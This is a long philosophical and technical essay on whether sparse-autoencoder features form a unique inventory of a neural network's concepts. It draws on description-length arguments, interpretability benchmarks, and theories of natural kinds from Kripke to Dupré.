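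*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) compares language models that predict the next token with a text model that learns by predicting the representation of one view of its input from another. This model has 109 million parameters and scored 0.184 for agreement with vision models. The best next-token model in the comparison, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154 despite being about 660 times larger. So agreement depends a great deal on what a network is trained to do, and scale alone is an inefficient way to increase it. A defender of the Platonic view could still answer that the new objective is better at recovering the one reality behind text and images.

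Existing networks are poorly suited to deciding between the two hypotheses, because almost all learn from pictures that people took and text that people wrote. Bosch and colleagues recommend testing networks trained with much less familiar data and goals, such as ones that learn from smells or echoes. If those networks also converged with image and text models, the Platonic view would look much stronger.

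A further, philosophical argument against expecting one best representation is that the variables an observer needs depend on what they choose to predict. Supporters of universality often use the example of a gas, whose energy, volume and number of particles are enough for any observer to predict its large-scale behaviour. But an observer who chose to follow individual molecules would need other variables. Physics uses different theories at different scales, and their concepts don't always translate neatly. Temperature, for instance, applies both to a gas of molecules and to radiation, though their microscopic constituents are very different. Adding satellite images and medical scans to a network's training data would cover more scales, but people would still have chosen what to record and how.

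This is a good reason not to generalise from today's networks to every possible intelligence, but it is a weaker argument against a determinate inventory for one network. Once training has fixed the scale and the task, there may be a single best set of variables for them, even though a scale had to be chosen.

### Fodor and Lepore against Churchland

Philosophers debated how to compare concepts across networks long before anyone trained an SAE. Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and that two concepts are similar if their positions are close. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected, in *Holism* (1992) and later papers, that closeness makes sense only within one space, and two people's brains, or two networks, have different spaces. To say that one person's concept of a dog is close to another's, we would first have to know that the dimensions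 of the two spaces stand for the same things. That presupposes sameness of meaning, which the theory was supposed to explain.

Churchland replied in 1998 that we should compare how concepts are placed relative to each other. He drew on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who published a full account in 2000. Suppose one network has two neurons and represents "dog" at (0, 0), "wolf" at (3, 0) and "teapot" at (0, 4). Another has three neurons and represents them at (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 4) and (1, 5, 1). The positions can't be compared directly, but in both networks the distance is 3 from dog to wolf, 4 from dog to teapot and 5 from wolf to teapot. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours and measured how closely such distances correlated between networks. The networks had similar arrangements even when they received the colours in different encodings or had different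 numbers of neurons.

This removes the need to match dimensions, but we still have to know which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. We can't always work that out from distances. Twelve months and twelve hours could lie on identical circles, for example, and we couldn't tell them apart by their geometry. Laakso and Cottrell could pair the points because both networks received the same colours, and Lan and colleagues paired latents by their activity on the same text. Both methods rely partly on the networks' links to the outside world. That is hard to reconcile with the view that meaning comes entirely from relations among concepts, but it is no reason to avoid these methods when comparing two networks.

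### Whether features can be counted

Grindrod (2026) returns to this dispute in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. Holism here is the view that words get their meaning at least partly from their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings near each other. But two words can be close in one model and far apart in another, so Fodor and Lepore's objection becomes a question about which model's space to use. Grindrod answers that two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. This reply only needs nearest neighbours to match across models, which is the kind of agreement that has held up best in tests of large networks. Distances, which Laakso and Cottrell's reply relied on, agree much less.

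Grindrod doubts that SAE features offer an alternative to holism. They seem to offer one because the meaning of "king" might be a sum of features such as "male", "royal" and "leader", with no need to mention "queen" or "prince". But being able to rebuild something from parts doesn't make the parts meaningful. If we printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten strips, we could reuse many strips to make other words, but we would learn nothing from them about what the words mean.

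The features also look unsuited to be the building blocks of other meanings. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, the strongest of the four main latents in Bricken and colleagues' SAE is one for forms of "grow", which already contains most of the meaning that the features were supposed to explain. Latents from Gemma 2 include ones for salt, roofing materials and air conditioning, which are unlikely components of other meanings. Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units alongside words, and that holists can add them to the same network of neighbours.

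But a network of neighbours needs separate items to connect, and between any two directions in activation space there is always a third. If every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many features, and none would have a nearest neighbour because another direction would always be closer. Grindrod answers that most directions aren't features. We wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning", or between "Helen Keller" and "Jane Goodall", so the space of meanings must be at least partly discrete.

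That is plausible for these examples, but it rests on intuition, and Grindrod allows exceptions such as "tall". The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters is another difficult case, because points on the curve between two latents stand for intermediate counts. A researcher can always make the items countable by choosing a finite list, as Huh and colleagues did with 1,024 captions. But Koepke and colleagues showed that agreement about neighbours changes as the list gets longer, and for features the length of the list is the size of the dictionary.

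A countable inventory is also not enough to settle what its features mean. The six directions on a circle and the six rotated ones are both finite lists, but they give each feature different neighbours. If a feature's neighbours determine its meaning, there has to be a fact about which list is right. Grindrod's defence of holism therefore requires an inventory that is at least partly determinate, and agreement between networks can't supply one.

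## Choosing a dictionary by description length or by purpose

A general preference for simple explanations might settle which of several dictionaries is right, even though agreement between networks doesn't. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) notes that a dictionary with one entry per activation does best on both reconstruction and sparsity, so these two measures can't determine even the dictionary's size.

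### Counting bits

Minimum description length is a rule for choosing the simplest explanation. We imagine sending the data to someone else, and count the bits in the whole message:

total = bits for the dictionary + bits for each input's code

The dictionary with the smallest total wins. A larger dictionary may shorten the codes, but it has to save enough to cover its extra entries. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett also tied the reality of a pattern to whether it lets us compress the data.)

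The coloured shapes, with all nine combinations equally common, can be encoded with a dictionary of six latents (three colours and three shapes) or a dictionary of nine composites. The strengths never vary, so the code only has to specify which latents fire. With the first dictionary, two of the six latents fire, and specifying one of the 15 possible pairs takes log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits. With the second, one of the nine latents fires, and specifying it takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

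Suppose describing each direction takes 800 bits, as it would with 100 dimensions and 8 bits for each number. The three extra directions add 2,400 bits and save 0.74 bits per input, so they shorten the total description after about 3,300 inputs.

But the code for six latents is wasteful, because it includes names for pairs that never occur, such as red with blue. If the code is restricted to one colour and one shape per input, it needs only 3.17 bits to specify one of three colours and one of three shapes. The larger dictionary then never gives a shorter description, however much data there is.

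| Inputs | Six latents, any pair | Nine latents | Six latents, one colour and one shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,707 bits | 10,370 bits | 7,970 bits |
| 10,000 | 43,869 bits | 38,899 bits | 36,499 bits |

The result also depends on which inputs occur. If each colour always came with the same shape, three composite latents would describe everything at 1.58 bits per input, fewer than any other dictionary here. That would be true even if later layers used colour and shape separately.

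### Description length for SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this rule to SAEs. If an SAE has D latents and L of them are active, the code for one activation takes at most about

L × (B + log₂ D) bits

where B is the number of bits for each strength and log₂ D is the cost of naming a latent. For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active per token, and 7 bits for each strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers at the same precision would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. The formula then gives about 2,006 bits, although the paper reports 13,993, apparently from multiplying 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. The SAE is still the cheapest, but the comparison favours it, because it captures only 93% of the variance and the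 alternatives are exact.

These figures leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues reason that the dictionary's size is fixed, so with enough data the codes make up most of the description length. This holds for the SAE with 25,000 latents, whose directions would add only about 0.02 bits per activation over 8 billion activations, but not for a dictionary that grows with the data. If each of the 8 billion activations had its own entry, naming an entry would take only 33 bits, far fewer than 1,405, but the 5,376 bits needed to send each direction rule out this dictionary.

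Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried the rule on SAEs for images of handwritten digits. They compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error and measured how many bits it took to encode the latents' strengths. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned something close to whole digits, while narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments. The shortest codes came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is encouraging because many people would have chosen strokes, but digits are much simpler than text.

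### Where the preference comes from

Minimizing description length and maximizing sparsity can lead to different choices about feature splitting. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have a latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer latents active on average. Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the bits needed to report whether each latent fires. If A and B are independent, two latents take 0.938 bits per input and three take 0.954, so the two-latent version has the shorter description. If B is present 80% of the time that A is, two latents still take 0.938 bits but three take only 0.685, so the three-latent version is shorter.

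Hierarchies give a similar result. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of these mention a bird. Sparsity favours one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which is the pattern behind absorption. Encoding whether each of those two latents fires takes 0.938 bits per input on average. If the "animal" latent also fires for birds, the bird latent needs encoding only when an animal is present, and the total falls to 0.922 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this hierarchical code is always shorter, so counting bits can remove the reward for absorption.

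But a code that takes into account that the separate latents never fire together would need only 0.922 bits for them too. More generally, if two dictionaries both rebuild every input exactly, the best possible code takes the same number of bits with either, since it only has to identify the input. Any remaining preference comes from the size of the dictionary or from restrictions on the code.

Ayonrinde and colleagues restrict the code because they want people to be able to understand each latent without tracking the others. They therefore add up description length latent by latent or, in a hierarchy, tree by tree. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly points out that zip files are short but don't help anyone understand the original. The restriction is sensible, but it concerns what people can understand rather than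 what the network computes.

The researcher also has to choose how much error to accept. If we accept a squared error of 1 for the coloured shapes, three colour latents are enough, with a description length of 1.58 bits per input. Three shape latents give the same error and description length, but the two dictionaries share no directions. The six directions on a circle and their rotated copies also have equal description lengths. These ties show that description length can't always make an SAE's explanation unique, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) credit it with doing so in *Evaluating Explanations*.

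Later work has made the conflict between short codes and clear concepts more precise. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, count the average number of active latents instead of bits, and leave out the cost of the dictionary. They consider perpendicular concepts of length 1 and latents that each represent a single concept. For such a dictionary,

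average squared error + average number of active latents = average number of concepts present

A coloured shape contains two concepts. The six single-concept latents can represent it without error if two are active, but with only one active the error is 1. The nine composite latents can represent it without error using one active latent. Mencattini and colleagues prove that whenever the best SAE at a given level of sparsity mixes concepts, an unmixed SAE that reconstructs at least as well must use more active latents. How many more depends on how often the concepts occur together. Minimising the number of active latents is therefore the wrong objective for a researcher who wants one concept per latent.

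### Choosing by task

Another option is to compare dictionaries on the task at hand, as Leask and colleagues advised. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made such comparisons easier by scoring more than 200 SAEs on eight tests. Three of the researchers also explored a test based on description length, but it isn't one of the eight. The table covers seven of the tests. The eighth measures whether suppressing latents can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without harming its other knowledge.

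| Test | What it measures | Number of active latents that tended to do best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | How well a latent's label predicts where it fires | Low |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent or a few can detect a known concept | Moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from using gender to guess someone's profession | Moderate |
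| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from rebuilt activations | High |
| Absorption | How often first-letter latents have exceptions | High |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French | High |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's latents leaves related concepts intact | High |

No dictionary scored best on every test. In the usual range of sparsity, nested SAEs did best on five of the eight, but TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, yet some with more than 200 active latents were the best at detecting a concept with a single latent. Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved labels and reconstruction but worsened absorption in most designs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise.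 They don't combine the scores into one, because the weights would be arbitrary.

Some of these differences may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that an SAE's scores on two of the tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, could fall the longer it trained. On artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Two of the nested SAEs' five wins came from these two tests. Chanin also found that different tests' rankings of the same SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs were very different and only 0.08 when they were similar. On several tests, the winner among similar SAEs changed with the training seed.

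A good score can also reflect very little about a network's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. According to Chanin, they also found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automatic labels, sparse probing and causal edits.

Still, different purposes do seem to favour different dictionaries. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared how well labels predicted the SAEs' latents with how well the latents steered the model. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that of two SAEs picked at random, the one with better labels is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when they kept only the latents that most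 changed the model's next-word predictions. People who want to read a model's activations may therefore choose a different SAE from people who want to control its output.

### Judging dictionaries on one task

A narrower purpose allows a more careful comparison. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model must identify the name that appears twice and give the other one. The researchers labelled each sentence with the two names and their order, and used the labels to build a dictionary for the task. They used this supervised dictionary as a benchmark for SAEs, which learn without labels.

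To test control, the researchers searched for a small set of SAE latents in each sentence whose replacement would have the same effect as changing a name or the order. This didn't require the SAE to have latents for the same three properties. An SAE trained on sentences of this type needed fewer changes than one trained on general web text, but neither did as well as the supervised dictionary.

So the first SAE is better than the second for editing names in these sentences. This conclusion depends on the task, but anyone can check it by repeating the test.

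### The negative results at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a practical task to decide whether SAEs were worth further investment. The task, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on in March 2025, was to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The researchers trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested the detectors on others.

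They expected SAEs to have an advantage over a linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation. A detector that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples, and so should cope better with new jailbreaks.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A detector with one SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 latents could, and it also worked on new examples of the same type, but it did distinctly worse on new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

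The latents did help the team find flaws in the data. For example, harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have used this instead of the content. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on such tasks with simpler methods. They argue in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that researchers should measure progress on useful real-world tasks.

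Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, citing several other negative results as well as their own. They also doubted that a model has a set of "true concepts" to find, though they recognise that their experiment is weak evidence on that question. If the model has no basic feature for harmful intent, the SAE could be correct without one, and the probe could be combining many smaller features. But the feature may exist and the SAE may have missed it. Either way, the probe detects harmful intent better, but it gives us only one direction and no inventory of what else the model represents.

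### Explanatory virtues

A useful dictionary could still be a poor explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging interpretability methods by "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. For example, an explanation should be accurate and consistent, and should make predictions that could turn out false. It should also be fruitful, meaning it works on data not used to construct it. They count usefulness on a practical task as one kind of fruitfulness, so on their account a dictionary's success at a task is some evidence that it describes the network correctly.

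They consider simplicity one of the most important virtues of an explanation, and they distinguish three measures of it: the number of things the explanation assumes, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Even counting things is ambiguous for the coloured shapes, because the dictionary of six has fewer entries than the dictionary of nine but more of them are active at once.

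Another important virtue is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. If an explanation can accommodate any result with a small adjustment, its success tells us little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary when no small change would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

They worry that SAEs do badly by this standard. Researchers can enlarge a dictionary or let more latents fire without giving a clear reason, and some latents barely affect the model's output, so their strengths are effectively free parameters. Choosing the dictionary's size by description length removes part of this freedom, but it doesn't ensure that the latents have much effect on the output.

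Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most promising approach is to turn an explanation into a proof of how well the network performs, as Wu and colleagues did for networks that combine permutations. Such a proof favors explanations that are both accurate and simple, but nobody knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models. The virtues can also conflict, and the framework has no fixed rule for weighing one against another. It can rule out a dictionary that is worse than another in every respect, but several others may remain.

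Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in their companion paper that a network has its own unique explanation, which consists of its internal computations. They call a researcher's explanation faithful if it predicts the activations at each layer. Both dictionaries for the coloured shapes pass this test because both rebuild every activation exactly. So even if the network has a unique explanation, matching its activations doesn't determine how to divide them into features.

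### Relative to a purpose, but not arbitrary

The choice of dictionary can depend on a purpose and still be objective. If we want to detect everything blue with a single latent, the six-latent dictionary can do this perfectly, while any one latent in the nine-latent dictionary catches at most a third of the blue shapes. If we want to detect blue squares instead, the nine-latent dictionary is better. Once we choose the purpose, facts about the network and its inputs determine which dictionary serves it. The same is true of description length once we fix the data, the code and the acceptable error.

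A choice is arbitrary if neither option is better for anything we care about. If two SAEs trained from different seeds serve our purpose equally well, we have no reason to call one's dictionary the correct inventory rather than the other's.

Even if we choose dictionaries by purpose, their success could be evidence for a single correct inventory. If the same entries worked best for steering, monitoring and predicting a model across many tasks, the simplest explanation might be that the network uses them. So far, what works best has varied from task to task, but the tests are so noisy that this is only modest evidence against a single inventory.

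Choosing by purpose is hardest when the purpose is to find dangers nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests with labelled examples cover only a small fraction of the concepts in a language model. We can use labelled examples of harmful requests to see which detector finds them, but we can't label examples of a danger we haven't imagined, so a dictionary that scores best on every available test could still omit it.

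## Theories of natural kinds applied to features

Some groupings seem to follow divisions that exist whether or not anyone draws them. All samples of zinc share a structure that copper lacks, whereas "things that cost less than ten pounds" reflects only a shopper's budget. Philosophers call groupings like zinc natural kinds. If features are natural kinds, an inventory could be correct in itself, not just the best for some task. Plato compared the search for natural classifications to carving at the joints, an image that Sharkey and colleagues apply to neural networks.

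Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* matches three theories with examples that suit them: essentialism with chemical elements, property clusters with biological species, and promiscuous realism with psychiatric categories. We can compare such theories by applying each to the same two latents. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for all base64 (the general latent), and a larger dictionary had narrower ones, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text (the text latent). The classic theories are about things like metals, emeralds and animals, so every verdict on these latents is inferred from a theory, not claimed by its author.

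A latent can fail a test for natural kinds even when the property named by its label passes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside a model and for a property of the input. Philosophers call the component a vehicle and the property its content. Base64 is unproblematic as content because a published standard defines it exactly. But a network could process base64 strings through dozens of unrelated states, so the standard doesn't show that the network has a single vehicle for them. The tests therefore have to apply to the network's states as well as to the strings.

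### Hidden essences

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argued that gold is necessarily the element with atomic number 79. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before they knew about protons, but a yellow metal with a different atomic number would not be gold. Hilary Putnam argued similarly in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and concluded that the liquid isn't water.

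On this view, a kind has an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines as a property or set of properties necessary and sufficient for membership. In the standard examples, the essence also explains the kind's other properties. The number of protons in an atom determines how many electrons it has when neutral, and the electrons largely determine how it reacts.

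The strings that the text latent responds to have something like an essence. Base64 takes three bytes (24 bits) and writes them as four characters of 6 bits each. In ASCII, a standard code for English letters and punctuation, every byte starts with a 0. The first character of each four-character group therefore starts with a 0, which limits it to 32 of the 64 possible characters, the capital letters and a to f. The second and third characters also have one fixed bit each, so they have 32 options too. Random bytes would meet all three conditions in one group out of eight, and in five groups in a row only once in 32,768 times. The strings follow this pattern because their bytes are text, much as gold reacts the way it does because of its atomic number.

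The latent itself is a harder case. Its encoder row and offset give a necessary and sufficient condition for when it fires, but every latent has one, even in an SAE trained on a random network. This condition is like what John Locke called a nominal essence, the definition we attach to a word. He distinguished it from a real essence, the inner constitution that produces a thing's observable qualities. For a latent, a real essence would be some structure in the network's weights that explains both when the state occurs and how it affects the output. An SAE's dictionary doesn't reveal such a structure, so neither latent qualifies on that evidence alone. If researchers found one for each latent, both would qualify, because essentialism allows one kind to contain another. For example, every chlorine atom has 17 protons, and every atom of chlorine-37 also has 20 neutrons.

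According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh Mellor called essences a gratuitous assumption, and John Dupré argued that essentialism is too limited for sciences such as biology. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* reports doubts even about chemical elements. Atomic and mass numbers define elements and isotopes exactly, but they don't determine which of the two levels an inventory should list. The isotopes of chlorine react almost identically, so chemists usually have no reason to separate them. Deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen, behaves differently enough to have its own name, and water made from it is toxic to animals in large amounts.

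### Grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked why some observations support a prediction and others don't. He defined something as "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we expect emeralds to be green after t. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that we can extend them from observed cases to new ones.

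"Green" can be defined by reference to a time, just as "grue" can, so the mention of a time is not a reason to reject "grue". If "bleen" means blue before t or green after it, then "green" means "grue before t or bleen after it". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions.

Feature absorption creates a similar problem. Suppose a researcher reads a hundred texts on which a latent fires, and every one contains a word starting with S. The latent might detect all S-words, or all S-words except "short", and both descriptions fit the sample. "Starts with S" is the entrenched description, but it was wrong for the latent that Chanin and colleagues studied in Gemma. Entrenchment reflects how people have classified things in the past, and an SAE's latents need not match those classifications.

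Both base64 latents pass the test of projectibility, since we can use their labels to predict which new strings they will fire on. But the test is too easy, since Heap and colleagues found that latents in random networks often pass it too. A stricter test would be whether we can predict a latent's effects when it fires. If suppressing the latent has changed the output in a certain way on a hundred inputs, it should do the same on the next hundred. Some latents from a random network might pass even this test, since a random network also has stable causes and effects.

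Hacking (2007) notes in *Natural Kinds* that Goodman preferred to talk of "relevant" kinds. A fact about nature may make a kind relevant, but the kind is always relevant to some purpose. On that reading, both latents can be good kinds, and the purpose determines which one matters.

### Quine on similarity

W. V. Quine's "Natural Kinds" (1969) explains why some predicates come naturally to us. We are born with a sense of which things are alike, and evolution shaped it because ancestors who grouped things badly made worse predictions. Science later replaces this sense with better standards. Quine writes that a person's system of kinds "develops and changes and even turns multiple as one matures" (reproduced in *Evolution Quotes*, 2012).

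Quine considered defining a kind by a typical example, the paradigm, and a contrasting one, the foil. The kind contains everything that resembles the paradigm more than the foil. Quine didn't think this worked for every kind, but it shows how a broad kind and a narrower one can both be legitimate. If the paradigm is "aGVsbG8=", the base64 for "hello", and the foil is an English word, the kind could include all base64. With a base64-encoded photograph as the foil, the kind could shrink to base64 that encodes text. Enlarging a dictionary may have a similar effect, because each latent then competes with more similar ones.

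A test based on Quine's account would also have to specify whose sense of similarity counts. A network has its own, since it gives some inputs similar activations and treats them alike in later layers. Training shaped these similarities by rewarding good predictions, roughly as evolution shaped ours. If the network treats base64 strings as alike, and those that encode text as even more alike, both latents qualify. Similarity comes in degrees, so it doesn't single out either level as correct.

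### Adversarial examples and artefacts

A network's measure of similarity can be very different from ours. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, applied Goodman's and Quine's ideas to classifiers that misclassify images after small changes. In one well-known case, changes too slight for people to notice made a network classify an image of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

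In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that the image alterations that fool neural networks contain patterns that help to identify real objects, although people can't see them. Researchers had first suspected that the networks had learned random noise in their training images. Ilyas and colleagues altered images until a network misclassified them, labelled each image with the network's wrong answer, and trained a second network only on these. The second network still classified ordinary images well, which it could only have learned to do from patterns in the alterations. When the researchers removed such patterns from training images, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate on ordinary images.

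These patterns are not natural by the standard of human perception. But Quine defended our sense of similarity only because it had been useful, so, as Buckner points out, other predicates could be useful too. A network might be detecting real properties that we can't perceive, and a science that used them might make better predictions, even if people found its explanations unsatisfying.

Buckner also raises the possibility that some of the patterns are artefacts of the way deep networks process images. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps us work out where the sun was, but there was no row of bright discs in the scene. The Gibbs phenomenon is another artefact. If we approximate an abrupt jump by adding up smooth sine waves, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump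 is, but gives the wrong value there. An artefact can therefore be reproducible and useful for prediction without being part of what we wanted to describe.

Buckner was writing about what networks detect in images, but we can extend his argument to SAE dictionaries. An SAE could add artefacts of its own to any already in the network. Absorption looks like one, since the sparsity penalty reliably produces it. A method that uses all the latents loses little, because the latent for "short" still carries the missing information, but someone reading a list of the latents would be misled.

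Buckner recommends developing a theory of how deep learning produces artefacts. Until there is one, researchers can triangulate, as sociologists do when none of their methods is fully reliable, by studying the same question with several very different methods and trusting an answer more if the methods agree on it. Absorption fails this test, since it mostly disappears in Bussmann and colleagues' nested dictionaries. Similar base64 latents in several dictionaries trained the same way are only weak evidence that the latents are real, because the training could produce the same artefact in each.

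### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis located the difference between green and grue in the properties themselves. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he proposed that a small number of properties are perfectly natural. Candidates include mass and electric charge. Things that share such a property really resemble each other, and these properties are just enough to describe the world completely. Other properties are less natural the more complicated their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

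An inventory of perfectly natural features would come close to what Leask and colleagues call canonical. But to apply the test, we have to know which properties of a network are basic. Suppose they are the outputs of neurons. The layer Bricken and colleagues studied had 512 neurons, so it takes 9 bits to specify one. A direction takes 512 numbers, or 4,096 bits at 8 bits each. A neuron that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean text would then be much more natural than either base64 latent, and the two latents would be equally natural.

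If the basic properties are instead "base64" and "encodes text", the general latent has the shorter definition, because the text latent needs both properties. But if they are "base64 that encodes text" and "base64 that encodes something else", the text latent has the shorter definition. "Green" and "grue" were interchangeable in the same way. Lewis avoids this problem by holding that there is a fact about which properties are basic, and he expects physics to discover them. But definitions written in terms of basic physical properties would describe charges in a computer chip, and they would change if we ran the same network on different hardware.

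Neither latent is perfectly natural on this account, and which one ranks as more natural depends on the starting list. For a network, the inventory was supposed to supply that list.

### Boyd's property clusters

Richard Boyd's theory works better for species, which change over time and rarely have a property that all members share and nothing else has. In papers including "Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa" (1999), Boyd argued that a natural kind can be a homeostatic property cluster. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which applies the theory to general intelligence in AI, gives three conditions: the properties tend to occur together, causal mechanisms keep them together, and membership can have fuzzy boundaries. Robins, for example, share a shape, a song and many habits. Common ancestry, interbreeding and adaptation to the same way of life keep these together, though an individual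 robin may lack some of them.

A latent can also have a cluster of properties. A base64 latent might fire on base64, make base64 characters more likely to come next, and reappear when researchers train another SAE. If these properties regularly occur together, they meet Boyd's first condition, but he also requires that something hold them together.

Training is one candidate. Suppose a later layer multiplies a feature's strength by a weight w, and the loss is (w − 1)², which is lowest when w is 1. If something moves w to 1.2, gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 brings it back to 1.1, then to 1.05, and closer to 1 with each further step. This resembles homeostasis in an organism. If earlier layers produced a signal for base64 and later layers responded to it as if it meant Korean, predictions would get worse, and training would tend to correct the mismatch.

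Once training stops, nothing corrects a disturbance, but the weights stay fixed. If the same weights explain both what triggers a state and what that state does, they can keep its properties occurring together, as an atom's structure does. They would then be a suitable mechanism in Boyd's sense.

Other mechanisms are outside the network. The base64 standard keeps the properties of base64 strings together, which makes the strings a kind but doesn't make the network's state one. An SAE's sparsity penalty can hold together a composite latent such as "blue square" even when the network represents colour and shape separately. To rule out an outside mechanism, researchers would have to show that the cluster depends on the network's own weights.

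Boyd's condition also rules out the direction in the earlier example that tracked French text and made the model write French when strengthened, because those two properties came from separate coordinates and no mechanism linked them.

The general base64 latent qualifies if some of the network's weights detect all base64 and pass the result to later computations. The text latent qualifies if further weights treat text-encoding strings differently. Both could be true, since *From Checklists to Clusters* notes that clusters can be nested. A person's reasoning, memory and perception form one cluster, and the distribution of these abilities across a population forms another. Comparing dictionaries doesn't show whether either mechanism exists in the network, so both latents are candidates, but neither has been shown to meet the condition.

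### Which mechanisms count

Boyd's theory seems to imply that we should split a kind when two mechanisms produce its properties, and merge two kinds when one mechanism produces both. In "Mechanisms and Natural Kinds" (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver objects that we have to decide how to count mechanisms. For example, a network might have one mechanism that predicts the next character in any base64 string, but a more detailed description might divide it into one set of weights for digits and another for letters. We would merge the latents under the broad description and split them under the detailed one. Researchers would then be choosing a level of detail for mechanisms instead of a dictionary size.

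That choice is more constrained than the original one, because researchers can test the consequences of mechanisms. If disabling the weights for digits doesn't change predictions for letters, there is good reason to count two mechanisms; there is less reason if predictions for both get worse. But many interventions will have partial effects. If disabling the digit weights makes letter predictions 20% worse, researchers have to decide whether that is enough overlap to count one mechanism.

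Boyd's theory may also exclude too much if we require a mechanism for every kind. No known mechanism holds an electron's mass and charge together, yet electrons are among the best candidates for a natural kind.

### Dupré's crosscutting kinds

Dupré accepts many classifications as real even when they conflict. In "Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa" (1981), Dupré observed that botanists placed onions and garlic in the lily family, which also contains tulips. That grouping was useful to botanists, but a cook needs a different one, and Dupré saw no reason to call only one of them real. *The Disorder of Things* (1993) develops this view, which Dupré calls promiscuous realism. A classification has to reflect real similarities and differences, but many do, and the appropriate one depends on what we are trying to find out.

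Biologists classify organisms in more than one way. Hacking notes that we can ask whether their classifications represent form and function or evolutionary history. We could similarly group latents by the inputs that activate them or by their effects on the output, and Templeton and colleagues' results suggest that these groupings would often differ.

Both base64 latents pass Dupré's test if each reflects a real similarity in how the network responds. The general latent is useful for finding encoded data of any kind, and the text latent for finding hidden messages. A division into letters and digits could be just as real, even though it cuts across the division between strings that encode text and strings that don't.

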